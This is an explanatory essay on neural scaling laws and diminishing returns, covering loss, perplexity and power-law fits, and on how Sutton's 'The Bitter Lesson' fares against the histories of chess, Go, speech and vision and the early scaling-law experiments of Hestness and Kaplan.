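# The bitter lesson and the spread of scaling laws despite diminishing returns

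## What scaling laws measure and what diminishing returns means

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to experimental results to relate a neural network's error to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. These formulas have encouraged the largest spending in the history of artificial intelligence, because they let a developer estimate how good a bigger system will be before paying for it. They also show that each improvement requires far more resources than the one before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported experiments in which doubling a model's size lowered its error by only about 5 percent. Many readers nevertheless took such results as support for *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually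 outperform methods built on human knowledge. Understanding how slow returns and enormous investment can go together requires knowing what "error" and "diminishing returns" mean here.

### Training a model and paying for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Kaplan and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

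Training is the search for good parameter values. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes its first stage, pretraining. Developers start with random parameters. They run real text through the network, compare the probabilities it returns with the actual next tokens, and compute the loss, a single number that measures how poor the predictions were. An algorithm then works backwards through the network and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real tokens more probable. The cycle repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

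Researchers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For the transformer, the standard design for language models, Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward, and the backward step costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so that

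C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling both the model and the data quadruples the bill.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages give the model access to it.

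Inference, or running the finished model, needs only the forward step, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. An answer that follows ten thousand tokens of written reasoning therefore takes far more compute than a one-line reply. Developers can also use inference compute to generate several answers to the same question and select the best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a developer pays for training once and every later query benefits, while extra inference compute improves only the query at hand.

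### Loss and perplexity

The error in most scaling laws is the pretraining loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8 after "I", "like" a probability of 1/2 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 1/4 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. The loss is their average, 1.39, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 would add 0 to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 would add 6.9.

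Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, in this case 4. Loosely, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens each time. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent because each determines the other. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, whose charts label the loss "log-perplexity".

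The same progress can look very different when measured in loss and in perplexity. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 is a 5 percent reduction in loss but a 9.5 percent reduction in perplexity. Because loss is a logarithm, a percentage change in it means little without knowing how much the predictions improve.

With logarithms to base 2, the losses on the three tokens in the example are 3, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2. Greene shows that a compression program using the model's probabilities would need almost exactly that many bits to store each token. Better predictions therefore make the compressed file smaller, which is why Pachocki can describe training a language model as training a compressor.

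No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero. Someone who has said "I really like" might go on in hundreds of ways, and even the best possible predictor could only give each continuation its true probability. The loss that would still remain is called the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that later researchers added a constant to the original formulas to represent this loss and interpreted it as the entropy of natural text, meaning its unpredictability. Scale can reduce only the loss above that constant, which is called the reducible loss.

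Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Researchers use text held back from training, since a model can memorise its training text. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how well it performs a task. Raschka makes this distinction but remarks that loss still tracks the performance users perceive well. RL training complicates the relation further because, as Kaplan notes, it can change what a model does for its users without being reflected in the pretraining loss.

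### Power laws and logarithmic axes

The simplest scaling law for compute has the form

L = a C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. This is a power law, and b is its scaling exponent. Multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by a corresponding factor, wherever on the curve one starts.

Suppose a = 4 and b = 0.05, with compute measured in units of the smallest run. This value of b is close to the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for compute.

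| Compute | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Fall in loss from the row above | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 54.6 | | |
| 10 | 3.57 | 35.3 | 0.43 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 24.0 | 0.39 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 17.0 | 0.35 | 0.00038 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 0.000034 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. If these points are plotted on ordinary axes, with a horizontal axis one metre long, the run of 100 units lies one centimetre from the left edge, and the loss has already dropped from 4.00 to 3.18. At ten centimetres the loss is 2.83. Over the remaining ninety centimetres it falls by another 0.31, so the curve looks almost flat.

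Logarithmic axes give equal space to equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log L = log a − b log C,

the equation of a straight line with slope −b. The five points now stand 25 centimetres apart, and the base-10 logarithm of the loss drops by exactly 0.05 from each to the next. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, introduces scaling laws by way of this straight line, the form in which most readers meet them. It is the right plot for checking whether a power law holds. It also hides the cost, since nothing in the look of the line tells a reader that the last step took nine thousand units of compute and the first step nine.

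The exponent, b, determines how much more compute is needed to reduce the loss. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, which is about a thousand times as much if b is 0.1 and about a million times as much if b is 0.05. Small disagreements about b therefore lead to very large disagreements about how much money is needed.

With an irreducible loss, or floor, E, the formula becomes L = E + a C^(−b), and the line is straight only after subtracting E from the loss. Zhao warns that a mistake about this floor distorts the exponent. For example, subtracting an assumed floor of 1.5 from the table's five losses gives an average slope of about 0.1, twice the exponent used to generate them, though the points no longer lie quite on a line. Over a limited range of compute, a slow decline towards zero can look much like a faster decline towards a floor.

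The word "law" is too strong. Zhao describes scaling laws as regularities within one family of experiments, useful as long as the model design, data mixture, and training and measurement methods stay comparable.

### Four meanings of diminishing returns

In its mildest sense, "diminishing returns" means falling marginal gains, where each added unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the unit before. Every power law of this kind has this property along its whole length. The slope of the curve is −ab C^(−b−1), so with b at 0.05, doubling compute cuts the gain from the next unit to 48 percent of what it was. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that the work of Kaplan and colleagues made performance predictable and formalised diminishing returns at the same time. Falling marginal gains are therefore exactly what the formula predicts. Whether they are worth their price depends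 on what a model with a lower loss can do.

Logarithmic growth is a more specific pattern, in which a score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute and has no upper limit. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses this pattern in OpenAI's charts for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The charts showed o1's score on a mathematics competition rising in a roughly straight line, but only the horizontal axis, for compute, was logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart means that steady progress needs exponentially growing compute. The usual chart of Moore's law also shows a straight line, but its logarithmic axis is the vertical one, for the number of transistors on a chip, so the line means that the quantity people want is growing exponentially.

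A power law with a small exponent resembles logarithmic growth for a while. In the table, the loss falls by 0.43, 0.39, 0.35 and 0.31 over successive tenfold increases in compute, and on a noisy chart those drops could look constant. The difference becomes clear over longer ranges, because the loss levels off as it approaches a floor, whereas a logarithm has no limit. In both cases, progress can seem steady from year to year if compute keeps multiplying at a steady rate.

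Saturation means that a measure is approaching a ceiling, or a floor for loss. Any test with a maximum score must saturate eventually. Forethought describes experiments in which researchers ran a model many times on each problem and kept the best solution. The share of problems solved followed an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, nearly straight between about 20 and 80 percent and flatter at both ends. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and found that it levelled off near 95 percent, with each further tenfold increase in compute adding only one or two percentage points. This is good reason to expect MMLU-Pro scores to rise little further, but weak evidence that the models themselves will improve little, since a test with harder questions would still leave room for higher scores. Zhao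 also notes that a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate while the underlying loss keeps improving.

Saturation can also come from a bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues use "diminishing returns" to describe the effect of increasing model size while holding the data fixed, or the reverse. The loss then levels off at a value determined by the fixed resource, and falls again when that resource is increased.

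A shortfall is a result worse than the fitted curve predicted, and it is the only one of the four that is evidence against the curve. If a developer fits a power law to the first four rows of the table, it forecasts a loss of 2.52 for the next run. A result of 2.52 would match the law, even though each unit of compute reduced the loss by less than a tenth as much as in the row above. A result of 2.70 would be a shortfall, for which Zhao's candidate causes include a shortage of good data and a new hardware bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues saw no such departure at the upper end of trends that spanned more than six orders of magnitude, though they expected the curves to flatten at some point, since the loss cannot reach zero. A shortfall can also come from a poorly chosen formula. If the forecaster leaves out the irreducible loss, results will fall short of the forecast as they approach that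 limit, and the forecaster may report a breakdown in the law when a better fit would have predicted the same results.

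## The Bitter Lesson of 2019 and the history behind it

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) appeared the year before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling curves, and it contains no exponents or forecasts. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew his evidence from the history of AI, mainly chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. That history supports a narrower claim than many readers took from the essay, and some of the cases support that claim much better than others.

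### The argument

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sutton generalises it to an exponential fall in the cost of computation, and calls this the ultimate reason why general methods outperform others. If the cost halves every two years, a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. Sutton thinks most researchers work as though the computation available to them will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, the available computation grows too much for that assumption to hold.

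Sutton sums up the record in four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers enjoy it. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

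Sutton expects two kinds of method, search and learning, to keep improving however much computation becomes available. A search program works through possible moves or solutions and picks the best it finds, so extra computation lets it examine more of them. A learning program adjusts itself to examples or to the results of its own attempts, and extra computation lets it use more parameters and train for longer. Sutton concedes that researchers could combine these methods with expert knowledge, but thinks they seldom manage it in practice. Working on one approach leaves less time for the other, researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge complicates a program, making it harder to scale.

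Sutton also argues that designers should build in only "meta-methods", meaning procedures that can discover ideas such as space, objects and symmetry for themselves. In his view, these ideas are part of an endlessly complex outside world, and nobody will ever finish writing them into a program by hand.

The bitter lesson ranks two kinds of method as computation grows, without giving a rate at which either improves. Suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 points on a test with one unit of compute and gains 2 points with every tenfold increase. A general learning program starts at 30 points and gains 10 with every tenfold increase. The learning program catches up at about 5,600 units and leads from then on. Both programs have diminishing returns throughout, since each needs ten times the compute to repeat its last gain. If the price of compute halves every two years, a laboratory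 that starts with one unit and keeps the same budget can afford 5,600 units in about 25 years.

In the essay, Sutton advises researchers on which methods to study but never says how much they should spend on running them now. A reader could therefore accept all of it and work on general methods while waiting for cheaper chips. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, describes how the essay nevertheless became associated with a popular belief, "Scale Is All You Need", and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers were responsible. The slogan does not appear in the essay, and researchers still have to develop the meta-methods Sutton recommends.

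### Chess and Go

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) explain why looking further ahead takes so much computing power. If each player has ten moves to choose from, each additional move ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by ten. Counting both sides' moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

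In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton presents the match as a victory of massive, deep search over researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. He says they complained afterwards that brute force was not how people played. According to slides its designers prepared for the Hot Chips conference, Deep Blue used 30 computers, each with 16 special chess chips, which together examined an average of 200 million positions per second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimated that an ordinary processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of these chips did for a single position.

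The same slides, however, put chip speed second. The designers wanted the chip to contain every evaluation term they could find in chess books and terms for every known weakness of computer players, with room to add more if new weaknesses appeared. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, counts roughly 8,000 features in Deep Blue's evaluation function. One of them gives a rook blocked by a pawn about half the credit it would get on an open line, provided the pawn might capture an enemy pawn. According to the Deep Blue team, this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Many others came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions of the machine had lost. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three members of the team, list the complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the victory, along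 with the search chip and the parallel hardware.

Deep Blue was thus a hybrid, and it fits Sutton's story only in part. It shows that a program could beat the champion without choosing its moves the way people do, but not that expert knowledge had become useless. Nielsen guesses that an entirely self-taught program built in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue, because there was too little computation to train it well. AlphaZero, built twenty years later by the AI company DeepMind, is a much clearer example of Sutton's point. It started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

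The change was still incomplete in 2020. Beren (2020), in *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, pointed out that the best chess programs of the time guided their search with many kinds of heuristics, exploration techniques and learned value functions, which estimate how likely a position is to lead to a win. The heuristics count against Sutton's argument, but the learned value functions do not, since learning them through self-play is one of the methods he recommends.

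Go is the stronger example, partly because search alone was hopeless there. After each player has made one move, a chess game can be in any of 400 positions and a Go game in just under 130,000. Early Go programs tried to use human knowledge to avoid search, and Sutton regards those efforts as irrelevant or worse. In 2006, programs began using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations from a position and concentrates on the moves that have gone well. Thompson and colleagues report that this took computers to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. The developers of MoGo, one such program, moved it onto a supercomputer in 2008. That much computation became worthwhile only after people had found a better algorithm.

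In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one. It ran on 1,920 general-purpose processors and 280 graphics processors. It also drew on human knowledge. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence noted in *Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt* (2016) that AlphaGo had learned from a large history of professional games as well as from games against itself. DeepMind trained the next version, AlphaGo Zero, without the professional games, and it became the best Go player in the world after three days of playing against itself, as discussed in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017). Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero more than 1,300 points above the best human on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

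AlphaGo Zero is the best single piece of evidence for Sutton's essay. DeepMind removed the human examples and the program became stronger, as one would expect from Sutton's third observation, that built-in knowledge can inhibit progress. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objects in its post that AlphaGo Zero's knowledge of Go remained implicit, because people could access it only by playing against the program. That would hardly trouble Sutton, because if the contents of minds are as complex as he believes, nobody should expect to extract them as a list of principles.

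The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a different difficulty in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Sutton had drawn his examples from games, speech and image labelling, where the task is narrowly bounded, and Marcus argued that common sense has no such bounds. His evidence was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a prompt about a broken bottle that had held toy soldiers, it wrote that the soldiers would probably "follow you in there". Later models rarely make mistakes of that kind, so GPT-2's error was a poor guide to what learning from text could achieve. Yet Marcus was right that Go is unusual. Its rules are exact and every finished game has a definite winner, so a program can turn computation directly into new training examples, whereas more processors do not produce more recordings of human speech.

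### Speech and vision

In Sutton's account, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Many entrants relied on built-in knowledge of words, phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, and Sutton reports that these statistical methods won and gradually changed all of language processing.

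A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a sequence of hidden states, which might represent parts of phonemes. Each state has certain probabilities of leading to the next state and of producing particular sounds. Training estimates these probabilities from recordings. To recognise a sentence, the program searches for the sequence of states most likely to have produced the recorded sounds. The approach therefore uses both of the methods Sutton favours, learning and search. But a person still decides what the states represent and which may follow which, so the winning approach still used some linguistic knowledge, though less than its rivals.

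Sutton names none of the entrants and gives no error rates. His account shows the direction of the change more clearly than its causes, since the statistical systems gained from recordings as well as faster machines. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, used to joke that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Rogers (2026) quotes the line in lecture slides as an early instance of the bitter lesson in language processing, then asks why scaling should also require more data if compute is the solution.

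Others had made this point in 2019. Floris den Hengst (2019) argued that Sutton had overlooked data, which may have been at least as important as computation and may have natural limits for some tasks. Den Hengst added that even methods that learn without labels need carefully chosen datasets so that researchers can evaluate and tune them. Max Welling, a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, had posted a reply to Sutton by 25 April 2019. He also discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute in an interview with TWIML AI, a machine-learning podcast.

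Textbooks describe this trade-off in terms of inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learning program to prefer some explanations of its data over others. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states that the smaller the training sample and the harder the problem, the stronger the built-in assumptions must be. Human knowledge therefore loses its value as computation grows, as Sutton claimed, only if data grow too or the program can generate its own. A Go program could do so by playing against itself, but speech recognition needed people to keep recording, and often transcribing, what other people said.

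Computer vision shows the trade-off most clearly. Early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Later ones relied on hand-designed descriptions of small image patches, such as SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). Convolutional neural networks then replaced these descriptions with learned ones. These networks slide small filters over the image, and training determines the numbers in each filter. Since the same filter applies everywhere, a network that has learned to recognise an ear in one corner of an image can recognise one in any other corner.

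*A Better Lesson* (2019), which the roboticist Rodney Brooks published about a week after Sutton's essay, raised six objections. The first was that people had designed convolution, to deal with the fact that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought it pedantic to make a network learn this, and expected that doing so would take many orders of magnitude more computation. For a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to every point of an equally large output needs about 2.5 billion weights, while a convolutional filter of three by three pixels needs nine. Sutton had partly conceded this, writing that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

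Within two years researchers had shown that they could do without convolution too. In *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On*, Nottingham describes the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. It cuts an image into patches and learns from examples which ones to relate to each other. It achieved state-of-the-art results once trained on more than 300 million images. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) cites a finding that transformers, which have no hard symmetry constraints, can learn to respect a symmetry better than networks whose designers imposed it. The paper recommends flexible models with a mild preference for simple solutions. Such models did well on both small and large datasets.

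Brooks was therefore right that a network needs far more data to learn what convolution builds in, but wrong to think that nobody would find this worthwhile. Hundreds of millions of images can teach a network what it needs, but convolution is still useful when there are fewer. This fits Sutton's second and third observations fairly closely, although his phrase "always helps in the short term" sounds less dismissive of built-in knowledge when the short term includes everyone who lacks 300 million images.

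Brooks's second objection concerned colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. He blamed the lack of it for an error by a network trained for self-driving cars, which mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed-limit sign. A person who knows that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white would not confuse the two. Larger training sets might fix this, but people would have to assemble and label them, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge. This is a fair reply for labelled images, but it does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which had no human examples, and it applies only partly to pretraining on text, which people wrote but did not have to label.

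The debate over computer vision continues. In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Woods (2026) reports that Vincent Sitzmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks computer vision "as we know it" is about to disappear. Researchers still adapt models to particular tasks, such as tracking points or reconstructing a scene in three dimensions. Sitzmann expects a single model that perceives and acts to make these intermediate steps unnecessary. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (Brown IVL, 2026), a reply from Brown University, questions whether action is the sole purpose of vision. Someone may still want a three-dimensional map of a building for its own sake.

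### What counts as human knowledge

Several of Brooks's objections make the same complaint, that a network that learns from data still depends on human ingenuity because people choose its structure and how it trains. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that such networks succeed without human knowledge. Bailey (2019) summarised the complaint similarly in *The Wrong Classroom*, saying that the search and learning worked because of these design choices, so the successes were never pure search and learning.

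Sutton's distinction between meta-methods and their discoveries offers an answer. He never claimed that programs could design themselves, and he wants people to invent general learning algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search qualifies because it applies to many games and planning problems, unlike a rule about rooks behind pawns. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a useful test, which is that knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly passes this test, while a fixed list of visual features mostly fails it.

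Many other cases lie in between. Beren observed that recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time, model language far worse than transformers do, even with much more compute and data. Researchers had also steadily reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Beren found such progress hard to place within Sutton's framework, and wondered whether it was just more tinkering that further growth in computation would make obsolete. The transformer is general enough for Sutton to count it as support for his argument. But if he can count every human idea that scales as support, and dismiss every idea that doesn't as built-in knowledge, no result could contradict him.

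The word "ultimately" makes the claim even harder to refute. Nielsen complains that it gives no guidance about whether general methods will win in five years, twenty or a hundred. Suppose the learner in the earlier example of two programs gained 3 points instead of 10 from each tenfold increase in compute. It would still overtake its rival, but not until it had 10³⁰ units of compute. With prices halving every two years, a fixed budget would take about 200 years to buy that much. Sutton's statement would still be true, even though a hybrid would be the better choice for everyone now alive.

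The selection of cases raises a similar problem. Nielsen remarks that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by training a neural network, and human insight into algorithms has contributed far more than Moore's law to factoring large integers. Excluding these cases because they are not AI problems risks defining AI as whatever human understanding has trouble with, which would make the rule about AI true by definition.

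The most serious counterexamples come from physics, where the built-in knowledge is exactly correct. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of calculating how elementary particles interact. Some of its problems are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable once the designer enforces the right symmetries. Cranmer suspected that learning without them might take exponentially more data and compute, in which case cheaper chips would help little. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and proposed that the bitter lesson applies mainly where knowledge of a domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain why it held so well for speech and images.

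The dispute was still open in 2026. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models that predict the forces between atoms, asks whether researchers should build more physics into these models or collect more data and rely on training. It notes that in this field symmetries and conservation laws are facts about the world, not rules of thumb. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) finds that built-in structure can help language models too, but notes that fitting a model's design to its data is still largely a matter of trial and error.

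To be falsifiable, the bitter lesson would have to name a task, two existing methods, an amount of compute and a date. In that form, it holds for chess and Go over twenty years. For image recognition, the result depends on how many images are available, and in lattice physics the general method still performed worse when Nielsen wrote. None of these results refutes the broad statement, so it is useful as advice about where to look for better methods but much less useful as a forecast.

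### What each improvement cost

Sutton writes that search and learning keep improving with computation but doesn't say by how much. Thompson and colleagues measured the improvement in chess and Go, two of Sutton's examples, and in three economically important fields: weather forecasting, predicting how proteins fold, and oil exploration. For each, they collected records of how well successive systems performed and how much computing power they used. The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

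| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error in predicted temperature | 0.33 °F lower | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
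| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

In every field, steady gains took exponentially growing computing power, which is the logarithmic growth described in the previous section. A chess program gained 242 rating points from each tenfold increase in computing power, so gaining 726 points took a thousand times as much. Computing power in chess grew by about 38 percent a year, or tenfold every seven years, which should have added about 34 points annually. The measured average was 37.6. A plot of ratings over time would therefore have shown steady progress and no sign of diminishing returns.

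While planning the hardware to beat Kasparov, the Deep Blue team estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points. Hsu later wrote that IBM could have used the same chips to build a machine more than a hundred times faster than the Deep Blue of 1997, if it had been willing to pay for it. By the team's estimate, that machine would have been rated roughly 400 points higher.

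How bad such returns are depends partly on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply a program's odds against a given opponent by about four. That is still a diminishing return, but a milder one than the point gain suggests. Temperature errors are not measured on a logarithmic scale, so their returns can't be reinterpreted this way. The computing power of the US weather agency grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, while the error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 °F between 1972 and 2017.

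Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same records and found small exponents, from 0.02 for weather to 0.11 for oil. The power laws fit about as well as the logarithmic curves, so the data are not enough to determine which form is correct. The exponents for games deserve little weight because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding a thousand points to every rating would shrink the exponent without any change in play.

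A larger problem with the share of progress that the table assigns to computing power is that computers and algorithms improved over the same decades. A line fitted to computing power alone therefore also includes much of the gain from better software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994, some years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, also credited the success of game programs to a better understanding of the problems and to algorithmic insights, as well as to faster machines. The protein estimate rests on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 publications that Thompson and colleagues reviewed reported the amount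 of computing involved.

Computing power undoubtedly made some real difference. The researchers base this conclusion more on engineering tests than on their statistics. For example, before the weather agency asks for a faster machine, it can let a one-hour forecast run for two hours and check whether the result improves. The table is good evidence that progress in these fields required exponential growth in computation, but weaker evidence of how much of the progress computation alone produced.

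The cost records also complicate Sutton's ultimate reason, the falling cost of computation. Cheaper computation supplied much of the growth in computing power, but the landmark programs came at peaks of spending. Hardware costs in computer chess rose until Deep Blue played Kasparov and fell afterwards. In Go they peaked when MoGo moved to a supercomputer and again when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. All five fields went through long periods in which costs rose by orders of magnitude. IBM and DeepMind spent enough to win before Moore's law would have brought victory within an ordinary budget.

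Brooks's remaining objections concern the resources that networks need. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019. A network needs a great many examples where a person may need only a handful, and the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chips specialised for one kind of network would save power but tie their owners to that design. Above all, Moore's law was slowing. Brooks cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip moving from one year to twenty. At that pace, a tenfold increase in computation, and the 242 Elo points that come with it, would take 66 years.

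All of this affects when enough computation will be available and who can afford to use it, but it does not refute a claim about which method wins once the computation is available. Thompson and colleagues also worry that if prices stop falling, exponential growth in computation will mean exponential growth in cost, making further progress hard to pay for. Nielsen was more hopeful. He accepted that Moore's law would continue its gradual decline, but guessed that specialised hardware and chips built in layers could help make computation a million or more times cheaper over the next few decades. He also expected that many organisations might one day pay millions of dollars to train a network, though few would pay more than a few thousand when he wrote. He noted that this higher spending was not strictly relevant to an argument about the cost of each unit of computation, but would still help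 general methods.

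## 2017 to 2020: the first scaling laws for neural networks

Computers became faster and chess and Go programs became better designed over the same decades, so the historical records don't show how much each contributed to stronger play. From 2017 on, researchers measured the effect of scale in experiments that kept the method fixed and varied the data, the model size or the compute. The error fell in a very regular pattern, but more slowly than existing theory had predicted.

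### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field, they shuffled a large dataset and split it into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. On every subset they trained models of many sizes and kept the one that did best on data held back from training. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

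In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of training data.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Images labelled wrongly | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Tokens wrong | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
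| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1. For example, when a coin's bias is estimated by counting heads, the typical error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so quadrupling the number of flips halves the error. The exponent for language was very far from either value. The exponents in the table are only roughly comparable, because they depend partly on what counts as an error. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the model's five best guesses, the exponent for images rose from 0.309 to 0.488.

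Better designs did not make the curves any steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent when predicting words. For predicting characters, a different training algorithm, Adam, lowered the whole curve by about 5 percent but left its slope nearly unchanged. At an exponent of 0.094, that reduction has the same effect as training on about 1.7 times as much data, but a further 5 percent reduction from data alone would still require multiplying the data by the same factor.

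The power law also had limits for both small and large datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image models did no better than guessing. The researchers expected the curves to flatten with enough data, as they approached an irreducible error, but none of their real tasks had reached that point.

A developer could use such curves to estimate how much data a model would need to reach a performance target, but not yet to predict how well a model of a given size would perform. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out this gap, and in January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues offered formulas for language models that covered model size, data and compute together.

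### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The training text came from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, and the amount used ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

They fitted a separate law for each resource, in each case making sure that the other resources did not hold the model back.

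| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% | 1,500 times |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3.4% | 1,000,000 times |

The trends spanned about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. The fit was also poor for the smallest datasets.

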